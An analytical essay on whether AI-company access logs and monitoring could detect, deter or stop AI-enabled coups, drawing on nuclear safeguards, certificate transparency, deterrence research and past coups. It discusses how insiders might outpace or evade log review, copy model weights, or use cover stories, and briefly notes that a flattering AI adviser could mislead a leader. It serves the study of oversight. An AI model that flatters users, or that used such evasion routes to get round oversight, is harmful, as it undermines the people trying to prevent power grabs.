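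The IAEA has since moved towards a separate inspection plan for each country, based on what a government there could plausibly do. Its 2022 glossary still links the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals, but the chapter that used to list the goals no longer does. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether inspectors meet the goals. The American think tank FDD (2017) found that the agency's annual report for 2015 contained no information about this. An AI company that set a deadline for reviewing its access log could likewise stop reporting whether it met the deadline, unless someone required it to keep reporting.

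Technology can remove some of the delay. In *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) simulated the misuse of modern enrichment plants and found that inspectors would struggle to detect it in time, but that unattended instruments that send data to inspectors remotely could help. If cameras only record, their failures can go unnoticed until inspectors visit. In *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a presentation for the advocacy group he runs, Sokolski (2025) cites a 2005 internal audit which found that IAEA cameras had gone dark for more than 30 hours on twelve occasions over six years. The IAEA learned of this only when inspectors collected the recordings, which they had to do every 90 days.

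Sokolski also wants the IAEA to tolerate more false alarms. When inspectors test statistically whether material is missing, they usually cap the false alarm rate at 5% to limit pointless investigations. A more sensitive test would catch more diversions but raise more false alarms. At 5%, a plant tested once a year produces a false alarm about once in 20 years, so there may well be room for more. Reviewers of an access log can't simply copy the inspectors' tolerance, even though a missed coup might be as serious as a missed bomb, because a log with 1,000 sessions a day would produce 50 false alarms a day at the same rate.

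### Why nobody has a conversion time for coups

Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for an AI-enabled coup. The nuclear estimate has a clear beginning and end. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and the conversion is over when the metal parts are finished. Critics dispute the eight kilograms, but the amount needed is a physical quantity that can be measured. For a coup, nobody knows how many sessions or chips would be enough to overthrow a government, and it isn't obvious when a seizure becomes irreversible.

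There is also no data to check an estimate against. Cochran could use the records of 1945, but no one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the main lists of ordinary coups don't record how long each coup took. Even a good estimate would apply to only one route to power and one kind of log.

An estimate would also go out of date quickly. The IAEA gave the same 7–10 days for metal in 2001 and 2022 because the metalwork hadn't become much faster. But a new AI model might shorten the search for software flaws from weeks to days, and the estimate for the hacking route would be wrong as soon as the model was released.

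An analyst of coups could still borrow the IAEA's method. IAEA analysts list the steps by which a country could acquire material for a bomb, without judging whether the country wants one. The coup analyst could list the steps in each route to power and assume, as the IAEA does, that the plotter has already finished every step that leaves no record. Teams of experts could then time the remaining steps, for example by attacking a simulated military network with the newest models. Cochran recommends planning for the shortest plausible conversion time, and the same caution would make sense here. For some routes the remaining steps might take a few hours, and a government would then at least know that no log could protect it against those routes.

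A company can measure its own detection and reaction times now, and Schwartau advises starting there. An AI company could have someone run a session that looks like part of a plot, without telling the reviewers, and time how long it takes before the right person is ready to suspend the account. If it takes nine days, the company knows it can't stop an eight-day plot, although it still won't know whether anyone could carry one out.

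## Does the prospect of exposure deter someone who expects to win?

A log that is too slow to stop a coup might still discourage someone from attempting one. Even a modest risk of exposure would probably deter many people with privileged access to frontier models. But it probably wouldn't deter someone who values power far more than they fear prison, or who expects that nobody will be able to punish them after they win.

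### When an attempt pays

Suppose a plotter would gain *V* from a successful seizure of power and lose *C* from a failed one, compared with not trying. *V* covers whatever the plotter values about ruling, and *C* might be a long prison sentence. If the plotter expects to succeed with probability *p*, the attempt pays on average when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

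If *V* and *C* are equal, the plotter needs a better than even chance of winning. If *V* is ten times *C*, any chance above about 9% is enough.

Exposure is timely if defenders recognise the plot early enough to respond within the action window. Suppose the plotter has a 60% chance of success without timely exposure and a 10% chance with it. If the probability of timely exposure is *q*, the overall chance of success is 0.6 − 0.5*q*. The 10% is invented, and the 60% is slightly above the historical success rate for coups. The latest version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 coups that succeeded and 408 that failed between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%.

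| Value of success (*V*), if *C* is 10 | Chance of success the plotter needs | Chance of timely exposure at which they break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 53% |
| 50 | 17% | 87% |
| 90 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 9% | Even 100% is too low |

A plotter in the first row breaks even when the chance of timely exposure is 20%. Above that, the attempt has an expected loss. A plotter in the last row would go ahead even if timely exposure were certain, because a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 10 give an expected gain of 1.

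That last result depends on the chance of success that remains after exposure. If warned defenders could cut that chance from 10% to 5%, a 93% chance of timely exposure would be enough to deter the plotter. A government that visibly prepares its response might therefore deter someone whom no improvement to the log could deter. Raising *C* from 10 to 12 would also make deterrence possible, but in many countries the leaders of a failed coup already face death or life in prison, so there may be little punishment left to add.

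*V* could be very large in an AI-enabled coup. Forethought thinks that the winners might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals, and that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give them control over the rest of the world. But *V* depends on how much the plotter values winning. Many people would not want world domination a hundred times as much as they want to avoid prison, and some would rather avoid it altogether.

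### Exposure after success

The calculation so far gives no weight to exposure that comes too late. A plotter who has already won keeps the whole of *V* even if everyone then reads the log. Late exposure can deter only if someone is still able to make the winner pay. Let *K* be the cost they would impose and *r* the chance that they manage to impose it. Success is then worth only *V* − *rK* on average, and an attempt pays when

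*p* > *C*/(*V* − *rK* + *C*).

If *V* and *C* are both 10 and there is no chance of timely exposure, an expected later cost (*rK*) of just over 3 deters the plotter. The next table shows the *rK* needed when *V* is 100.

| Chance of timely exposure | Chance of success | Expected later cost at which the plotter breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 93 |
| 50% | 35% | 81 |
| 90% | 15% | 43 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |

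If the log never exposes anyone in time, later punishment has to take away nearly everything the plotter won in order to deter them. The threat of such punishment is useful mainly when the plotter already expects to fail.

By contrast, a certificate authority that issues certificates carelessly saves some money on checks, so *V* is small. *K* is the loss of most of its certificate business, which browser makers can take away months or years later because the authority still needs them.

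Chrome took about three years to fully withdraw its trust from Symantec, once one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015, Google found a precertificate for google.com in the Certificate Transparency logs that it hadn't ordered. Symantec said employees had issued it during testing, and fired them. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, reported more unauthorised certificates in the logs. In March, Google's engineers proposed withdrawing Chrome's trust gradually, so that Symantec's customers had time to replace their certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year, and Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

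Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided in 2024 to reject certificates issued after November of that year by Entrust, another large authority, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Chrome took the date from the log's signed timestamp, so Entrust could not get round the cut-off by backdating its certificates. Entrust arranged to keep serving its customers with certificates from SSL.com, a different authority, and sold its public certificate business to a competitor in early 2025.

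These penalties were slow and incomplete. Symantec still received about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. The threat of penalties also didn't prevent the errors, and Ayer's discoveries came after Symantec had received a public warning. Most of the errors look like carelessness, which the threat of punishment can reduce only by making managers spend more on checks. But no certificate authority could escape the penalties by waiting, because issuing bad certificates gave it no power over Google or Mozilla.

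A successful coup leader gains power over the people who would have punished them. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who overthrew Niger's president in 2023, became transitional president in 2025 and extended military rule until at least 2030, according to allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026). His government also dissolved the political parties. His role in the coup was publicly known, but no court in Niger was in a position to try him.

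### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. American officials were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests under a possible ban, and Iklé, who later ran the US government's arms control agency, thought they were neglecting what would happen after they caught someone. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his main claim, that detection will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

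An insider at an AI company might discourage a reaction by threatening to fire anyone who raised concerns, circumvent it by copying the model's weights before the company closed their account, and absorb it by accepting a fine that was trivial compared with the power they hoped to gain.

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, examines four possible consequences of getting caught. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than restoring it.

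Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might hesitate to impose them for fear of disrupting its other plans. He also saw that merely restoring the old situation deters poorly, because a violator gains if it gets away with the violation and is no worse off than before if it doesn't.

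In the model, restoration means that *C* is zero. This makes the right-hand side of the condition zero, so an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success. If an AI company responds to misuse only by suspending the account, a plotter who tries loses only the access they were misusing. Suspension can still stop a plot that needs the company's AI, but deterrence requires a further penalty, such as dismissal or prosecution.

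Iklé's preferred penalties would also have hurt the country that imposed them, which would have had to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The penalties could deter a violator only if it believed that the other country would accept both. Browser makers faced a milder version of this problem with Symantec, because rejecting all its certificates at once would have cut their own users off from many websites.

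Roberts, writing forty years later, thought the prospects for enforcement had improved in some ways. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling violations. Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders to accept American demands. That example is weaker now, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

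Roberts also found that countries rarely help to punish a violation that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's. In the 1980s the United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the American evidence than to act on it. Officials who would rather not confront a president could likewise argue about an ambiguous entry in an access log instead of acting on it.

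A coup plotter lives under a government with police and courts until they win, whereas no such authority stands above a state that breaks a treaty. Defenders against a coup lose this advantage once the plotter controls that government, and then almost no one but foreign states can punish the plotter.

### Africa's penalties for successful coups

Coups are a useful test of Iklé's argument because their leaders generally announce them. Soldiers appear on television and say that they have taken over, so exposure is certain and immediate. The consequences they will face are uncertain.

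In July 2000, African governments adopted the Lomé Declaration, which banned military coups and set out sanctions against governments that take power through them. The African Union (AU) took over this policy and suspends member states after coups. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counts 88 successful coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012, only ten of them after the declaration. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, use Powell and Thyne's data to count eleven between 2020 and 2025.

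| Period | Successful coups in Africa | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 11 | 1.8 |

The last row comes from a different list of coups, so the comparison is rough, but the fall after 2000 and the later rise are both large.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, make the best case that the African Union's (AU) policy against coups worked. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity under the policy, and estimate that the policy had a larger effect than the end of the Cold War. They also found that the AU deterred coups even in countries where they expected it to have little leverage. This is puzzling if plotters feared sanctions, because sanctions should hurt less in those countries. Plotters may have feared becoming outcasts more than losing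 money, or something else may have reduced coups across the continent. Souaré, who worked for the AU's Commission, credits other factors as well as the policy.

Coups returned even though the rules stayed in place. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, found that Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999. If the threat of sanctions had deterred plotters earlier, many had evidently stopped fearing it.

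One reason may be that the AU applied its rules unevenly. *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions*, from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, notes that the AU suspended every country on its list of coups since 2003 except Chad. Article 25 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance bars coup-makers from later governments, but ISS's *Strengthening the AU's sanctions regime* reports that many have taken office anyway. Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge* argues that by disregarding this rule, the AU and regional bodies have made it "profitable again" for soldiers to seize power. In the model's terms, *rK* has fallen. *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025) attributes the AU's decisions to impose and lift sanctions partly to its members' political interests.

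Sanctions can also strengthen the people they are meant to punish. ISS's *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* reports that economic sanctions by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, hurt ordinary people's livelihoods and made them more willing to support the coup-makers in the name of nationalism. Some of Mali's neighbours had reservations about the sanctions and increased their cooperation with its new rulers.

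Even prompt and consistent punishment may achieve little if the winner can tolerate it. The AU suspended Sudan two days after General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved its transitional government in October 2021, and in February 2026 it confirmed that the suspension remained in force (Saeed, 2026, *AU's Strategic Options for Sudan's Reinstatement*). Saeed worries that the suspension has reduced the AU's influence over efforts to end Sudan's war. One option he discusses is legitimising the military leadership, as the AU did when it readmitted Egypt.

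Guinea-Bissau's soldiers took power in November 2025, and the African Union (AU) suspended the country. The soldiers were due to hold elections on 6 December 2026, but Seneweb's *L'Union africaine dénonce le report des élections en Guinée-Bissau* reports that they have postponed the vote until 26 November 2028. The chairman of the AU Commission could do little more than urge them to reconsider. Sahel Intelligence's *L’Union africaine appelle le régime à revoir le calendrier électoral* reports that the authorities blame the delay on a lack of money and equipment. Other plotters can learn from this, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, a 2025 article on the recent takeovers, suggests that copycats are taking note of others' success.

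These cases are stronger evidence about punishing winners than about access logs, because they involve almost no exposure during preparation. They also happened in poor countries, some with long insurgencies, where soldiers may have had reasons to act that outweighed any likely sanction. A company executive with property and family abroad might be easier for foreign governments to hurt. But if that executive had taken over a country with the world's best AI systems, other governments might be afraid to try.

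How much the plotter wants to change may matter too. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* divides coups in dictatorships into those that replace the leader and those that replace the regime. Ruling parties and legislatures reduced the first kind but had almost no effect on the second. If people who overthrow a regime expect to gain more than those who replace only the leader, this fits the model, in which a safeguard that deters someone with modest aims can fail to deter someone with larger ones.

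### What deters ordinary criminals

The best evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary crime, where researchers can compare thousands of offences. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of this research, that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He prefers to speak of the certainty of apprehension, because punishment also requires a prosecutor to bring charges, a court to convict and a judge to impose a sentence. If apprehension and these three later steps each have an 80% chance, only 41% of offenders are punished. Most of the evidence concerns apprehension.

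Making sentences longer seems to do little when they are already long. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, exposed people who committed gun crimes to much longer federal sentences, and had no apparent effect on gun crime. Offending in Florida barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. California's "three strikes" law had more effect, as people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more had about 20% fewer arrests than a comparable group who faced less. Real offenders apparently respond less readily to a higher *C* than to a lower chance of success, whereas the model predicts that a plotter will respond equally to both. This is another reason not to expect much from harsher penalties for misusing AI.

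A modest penalty can deter people if it is nearly certain. In one experiment, courts threatened people who hadn't paid their fines with a short, imminent jail term, and many paid. An AI company might similarly do better to dismiss everyone who evades its access log than to rely on a treason trial that may never take place.

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. Nagin says that few studies have measured its effect and that the effect is unclear even in theory, since an offender might prefer to get a prison sentence over with. Tyler's review, published by NSI (2024), ranks speed second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Neither source covers an offender who becomes immune if the authorities are slow. A coup-maker may escape punishment entirely in that case, so speed matters because it changes how certain punishment is.

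Most relevant to access logs is Nagin's view that police deter crime mainly by being visible, and less by catching offenders afterwards. He calls this acting as sentinels, because a potential offender sees them and gives up the idea. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls, by contrast, found no improvement in catching offenders, probably because most people call well after the crime.

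Live monitoring that can interrupt a session is more like a police patrol, provided that users know about it, while an access log that reviewers read weeks later is more like an investigation. Patrols work best at the few places where crime is concentrated. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and junctions accounted for half of all calls to the police, and doubling patrols at such places cut calls by 6–13%. Offenders didn't simply move to the next street. A company could likewise concentrate its live monitoring on the few kinds of access most useful for a coup, such as access to unguarded models with a lot of compute.

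But a 13% reduction, though good for street crime, would be poor for coups, because a single success could be permanent. Fraud also rose less than robbery when Denmark was without police. An insider who misuses legitimate access behaves more like a fraudster than a robber, so visible monitoring may deter them less.

### Opportunists, accomplices and early penalties

A log can be a useful deterrent without deterring everyone. If Forethought is right that many potential plotters are opportunists, a log that removes easy openings could prevent most attempts before anyone starts planning. Executives and senior officials already have wealth, status and freedom, which makes *C* large for them, and most have probably never thought seriously about a coup.

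Suppose 100 people are in a position to attempt a power grab. *V* is 10 for 70 of them, 50 for another 20, and 100 for the last ten. With *C* at 10 and no log, all of them would gain on average from an attempt. A log that gives a 25% chance of timely exposure would deter the 70, and one that gives a 90% chance would also deter the 20. Either log would prevent most attempts, but the people it failed to deter would be those who want power most. They may also be the most likely to have sought a position from which they could take it.

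No one knows how strongly different AI executives would like to rule a country. No one has surveyed them, and their answers couldn't be trusted. Evidence from street crime gives Forethought's argument some support, since many offenders gave up rather than moving elsewhere when the police were watching.

Accomplices are easier to deter than leaders because they gain less and can lose just as much. A helper who expects a reward worth 2 and a punishment worth 10 would need to believe the plot has more than an 83% chance of success to join. The 60% chance in the example would be too low even without a log. Each extra log entry that names a helper gives them another reason to refuse or to report the plan. That adds to the case for requiring several people to approve sensitive runs, because a plotter then has to recruit someone whose name will be in the record.

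The need for helpers who could be frightened off was probably one of the strongest protections against coups in the past, and the one AI threatens most directly. A plotter who can use AI systems needs fewer helpers, and an AI system trained to obey one person has no career or family to protect. Forethought warns that even loyal supporters could lose their places to machines after the coup. But in 2026 a plotter inside an AI company would still need some human help, or at least colleagues who didn't ask questions, and a log could deter those people even if it didn't deter the plotter.

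Defenders can also punish preparation long before anyone can prove that it was meant for a coup. A company can dismiss someone for running an unguarded model without permission, whether they were planning a coup or trying to finish a project early. Nagin notes that the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing can hurt an offender more than the legal penalty, and that an arrest alone may cause them. An executive who had to explain an unlogged training run to the board could suffer in the same way.

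The Cline Center lists 281 coup conspiracies alongside 880 successful or failed coups, so about a quarter of the events it lists never became open attempts. This is a poor estimate of the chance of getting caught, because the count includes invented plots and misses undiscovered ones, but it does suggest that many plots are vulnerable before anyone acts openly.

A plot that takes several logged steps gives reviewers more than one chance to expose it. If it takes five steps and each has a 10% chance of leading to timely exposure, the overall chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That is double what it takes to make a plotter break even when *V* and *C* are both 10. Ten steps would raise the chance to 65%, which is enough to deter someone for whom *V* is 20 but not someone for whom it is 50. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent. They may not be, because reviewers who accept a good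 cover story, such as a project to test the company's own defences, at the first step may accept it at all the others.

The argument that exposure deters is convincing for junior staff and most managers, because they have a lot to lose, need other people's cooperation and can't rewrite the rules. It is much weaker for a chief executive who appoints the reviewers, and weakest for a head of state, who may be able to delay an investigation until it no longer matters.

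### Plotters who misjudge the odds or have little to lose

A plotter acts on the chances they believe they have, so someone convinced they can hide from the log will put *q* at zero, whatever the reviewers' record. Leaders surrounded by flatterers are prone to this mistake, and an AI adviser that flatters its user could make it worse. A company can help by publicising cases in which reviewers caught someone, though the details might teach a careful plotter what to avoid. Changing people's beliefs may still not change what they do. In one American study that Nagin cites, young men who reached the age of adult punishment raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

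The model also assumes that a person who doesn't attempt a coup loses nothing. That is wrong for a president who expects to go to prison after leaving office, or an executive whose company is about to collapse. If doing nothing would cost them *L*, an attempt pays when

*p* > (*C* − *L*)/(*V* + *C*).

With *V* and *C* at 10 and *L* at 5, the plotter needs only a 25% chance of success to break even. They expect to gain from trying until the chance of timely exposure reaches 70%, compared with 20% for someone who could safely do nothing.

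Exposure can also give a plotter a reason to continue. Suppose reviewers uncover a plot halfway through, and the plotter now expects the full punishment of 10 whether or not they go on. If going on means a 10% chance of gaining 10 and a 90% chance of losing 10, it is worth −8 on average, which is better than a certain −10. Exposure has therefore given the plotter a reason to hurry to finish, even at odds that would have kept them from starting.

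Penalties that grow with each step would reduce this danger, because the plotter would always have something to gain by stopping. If unauthorised access leads to dismissal and an attempted coup leads to prison, someone reviewers catch at the first stage still has a reason to stop there. Defenders may even have to offer leniency to someone close to success, which would make the next plotter less afraid of trying.

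## Can public exposure stop a seizure already under way?

Publicity has helped defeat several coups within hours or days of their first open move. It worked when people who could refuse an order, block a building or pass a binding vote learned that others would act with them. An access log could help in the same way only if its entries reached those people in time and were clear enough to act on.

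### Why officers wait to see who is winning

Naunihal Singh's view that officers join the side they expect to win rests on treating coups as coordination games. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of his book, describes these as situations in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". The plotters' main task is then to make success look certain before it is, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They do this by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them.

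Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, describes two of Singh's examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In one, rebels seize a radio station and announce that senior generals support them, claiming only as much as listeners will believe. Other soldiers see rebel troops outside important buildings and hear nobody deny the announcement, which makes them more likely to believe it. In the other, a plotter calls the top commanders to a meeting and tells them that they have all agreed to the coup. When commanders stay silent, the others think it is true.

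Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers supported the government. Those soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think, so each may wrongly believe the others have changed sides.

Publicity can therefore help either side. A televised appeal from a president who is still free makes a coup look less certain to succeed, but news that a plotter controls most of the drones in the capital might persuade undecided people to join.

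Suppose that a coup fails if at least seven of ten senior officers refuse its orders. An officer who refuses, rather than staying out of it, gains 5 if the coup fails and loses 10 if it succeeds. On average, refusing is the better choice if the coup has more than a 67% chance of failing. The table shows how this depends on what the officer expects from the other nine, assuming that they decide independently.

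| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance that at least six of them refuse | Does refusing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | No |
| 70% | 73% | Yes |
| 80% | 91% | Yes |

The officers could know the same facts about the plot in all three rows, which differ only in how far the officers trust one another to refuse.

### Private detection and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between knowing something and knowing that others know it. Each student in a class may know that the teacher will be late but think that nobody else knows. This is mutual knowledge. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

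Nobody can think through endless levels of who knows what others know. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience* (2026) proposes that people instead keep track of a few levels and treat any event that everyone witnesses as common knowledge. Participants in its two studies mostly reasoned this way, though they sometimes confused what different people knew.

A confidential access log could easily produce only mutual knowledge, where each reader knows about a problem but doesn't know that the others do. Suppose ten of its trusted readers each recognise the plot from the same alarming entry, but each waits because acting alone might end their career. An alert that listed everyone who had received it would make the entry common knowledge among the ten within minutes, without publishing any of the company's secrets.

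Citizens face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that officials respect people's rights only when doing so serves their own interest. That depends on citizens reacting together, which is hard to arrange when a violation affects some of them more than others.

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, builds on Weingast's argument with a model in which a ruler repeatedly divides a sum of money between herself and *n* citizens. Each citizen can protest at a cost of *c*, and the ruler falls if at least *k* of them protest, where *k* ≥ 2. A citizen who expects nobody else to protest would lose *c* and achieve nothing by protesting. So the ruler may be able to keep all the money every period, even if everyone can see exactly what she is doing.

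If everyone can see what the ruler keeps and what each citizen gets, better outcomes are also possible, because the citizens can treat any theft as a signal to protest. But Fearon shows that if each citizen sees only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler always keeps everything. Regular elections solve this problem because everyone can see when a ruler cancels one and can treat the cancellation as a signal to protest at the same time.

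A fixed publication time might make a missing log as easy to notice as a cancelled election. If a company had to publish a signed summary of its log at noon every day, anyone could see by 12:01 that it was missing, without interpreting any entries. But a missed deadline would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a cancelled election, which is rarely an accident. Certificate Transparency logs have missed their deadlines several times for technical reasons. If a software fault delayed the summary twice a year, people would learn to wait for an explanation, and a plotter could give them a false one.

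*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from the public. In its model, a person's influence on a coup comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and adding more people has no effect. If the model is right, crowds matter mainly through their effect on armed people, for example when they stand where soldiers would have to shoot them. The coups in Moscow, Turkey and South Korea give some support to both views.

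### Moscow, August 1991

On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, envoys from a group of senior Soviet officials visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. He refused to declare a state of emergency, so they left him there under guard, with his telephones cut off. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. On paper they commanded almost all the armed force in the country.

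At 6 a.m. on 19 August, state media announced that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Tanks drove into Moscow that morning. Boris Yeltsin had won the presidency of the Russian republic two months earlier. KGB troops had surrounded his country house, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. At 9 a.m. he and two colleagues issued an appeal that called the committee's actions a coup. He then went to the Russian parliament building, and around midday he climbed onto a tank outside and read the appeal aloud.

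The committee held a televised press conference that afternoon, and its nominal leader's hands visibly shook. The evening news, on a channel the committee controlled, showed Yeltsin on the tank. Officers across the country could now see that the plotters had failed to arrest their main opponent, and they knew that other officers could see it too.

Tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament, and a few tank crews moved to defend it. The plotters prepared to storm it in the early hours of 21 August. But officers in the KGB's special forces were reluctant to attack because they expected to kill many civilians, and several generals held back. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow that morning, about two days after the first announcement.

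Yeltsin had an elected office but hardly any troops. The coup failed because soldiers who answered to the plotters would not attack him, and the crowd discouraged them by making an attack bloodier. The plotters also made serious mistakes: they left Yeltsin free, left the parliament's telephones connected, and had no clear plan for dealing with resistance. If they had arrested him before 6 a.m., the same announcement might have convinced many officers that the coup had already succeeded.

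### Turkey, July 2016

On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, before Turkey's coup attempt began, an army officer told the intelligence agency about a plan to abduct its chief. The chief alerted the military's general staff, whose head had banned military flights by early evening. But the warning didn't reach President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who later said that he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law. The plotters had meant to start at 3 a.m., when most people would be asleep. They apparently realised that someone had talked, and started that evening instead.

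At about 10 p.m., soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul while jets flew low over Ankara, the capital. About an hour later, Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım said on television that part of the army was attempting a coup. Shortly after midnight, soldiers forced a presenter on state television to read a statement saying the armed forces had taken control of the country.

Erdoğan replied about a quarter of an hour later in a video call to a presenter at CNN Türk, a private channel. She held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to go out into the streets. Thousands went, and mosques repeated the call over their loudspeakers. The commander of the army based in Istanbul and other senior officers publicly rejected the coup, and police units fought the rebels. Rebel aircraft bombed the parliament with legislators inside. Erdoğan had left his hotel before the soldiers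 sent to seize him arrived, and he landed in Istanbul after 3 a.m. The soldiers on one of the bridges surrendered soon after dawn. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

Here the people who acted on the news had far more power than Yeltsin did. Erdoğan and his prime minister commanded the police and much of the army, and the loyal generals could send troops. Crowds blocked tanks, but armed units did much to defeat the rebels. The plotters had failed to win over most of the top commanders, and they never silenced private television or the mobile networks. The afternoon's warning stayed private and didn't prevent the coup, but it helped by forcing the plotters to start while the country was awake.

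### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law himself, in a televised address at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. His decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament. But under the constitution, the president has to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members votes to end it, according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. With 300 seats, that meant 151 votes.

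At 10:40 p.m. the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was livestreaming his drive to the Assembly and calling on legislators and protesters to join him, Dawn reports. The leader of Yoon's own party also called for a vote. The national police chief ordered his officers to seal off the Assembly, so some legislators had to climb over a wall and others never got in. Outside, a small group of protesters surrounded an armoured vehicle and blocked it until police cleared the way, according to Dayton Daily News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance during martial law*.

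Helicopters carrying special forces began to land at 12:27 a.m. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told commanders to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there" because the Assembly did not yet seem to have enough members for a vote (English text in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*). The special forces' commander also said he had orders to keep the number of legislators too low for a vote (The Peninsula, 2024).

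According to *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, all 190 legislators in the chamber voted at 1:02 a.m. to end martial law. The first helicopters had landed 35 minutes earlier. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m.

The court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. The unarmed legislators had a legal power that everyone understood. Before the vote, an officer might have wondered whether Yoon's declaration was valid. After it, the constitution plainly required Yoon to withdraw the declaration, so the vote gave the kind of public signal that Fearon's citizens need. Poor planning also helped. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes the attempt as badly planned and notes that nobody was killed or injured.

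### What would a log entry have added?

People can see tanks in the street or a president on television without a reviewer's help. The table shows how soon people reacted to the first public sign of each coup.

| Coup | First public sign | Until a leading opponent spoke out | Until the coup visibly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 6 a.m. announcement | 3 hours | About 2 days |
| Turkey | Soldiers on the bridges at about 10 p.m. | About 1 hour | About 8 hours |
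| South Korea | 10:23 p.m. address | 17 minutes | About 6 hours |

Once a coup like these had started, a log entry would have added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves. It could have alerted them at most a few hours sooner in Moscow and a few minutes sooner in Seoul.

A log entry could have been more useful before Yoon declared martial law. Opposition politicians in South Korea had said since August 2024 that he might be preparing to do so, and his office dismissed the claim. If one of his aides had used a logged AI model to draft the decree, the entry would have given the opposition some evidence. The government could still have called the draft a routine contingency plan, but legislators might have agreed in advance on how to reach the chamber if the police closed the gates.

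An earlier warning helps only if the people who receive it oppose the plot. In the Soviet Union, the natural readers of such a log would have been KGB officers, whose chief was one of the plotters. The Turkish warning did reach opponents of the coup, but they had only a few hours and didn't yet know how large the plot was. An ambiguous log entry might similarly disrupt a plan and make the plotters hurry without stopping them.

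These coups are also poor evidence of how often publicity works, because all three failed. Myanmar's army seized power just as openly in 2021, and mass protests followed within days, but enough soldiers obeyed orders for the generals to stay in power. Soldiers in Moscow and Seoul hesitated to use force, and in Turkey other armed units fought back. Where neither happens, a coup can succeed even if the public is fully aware of it.

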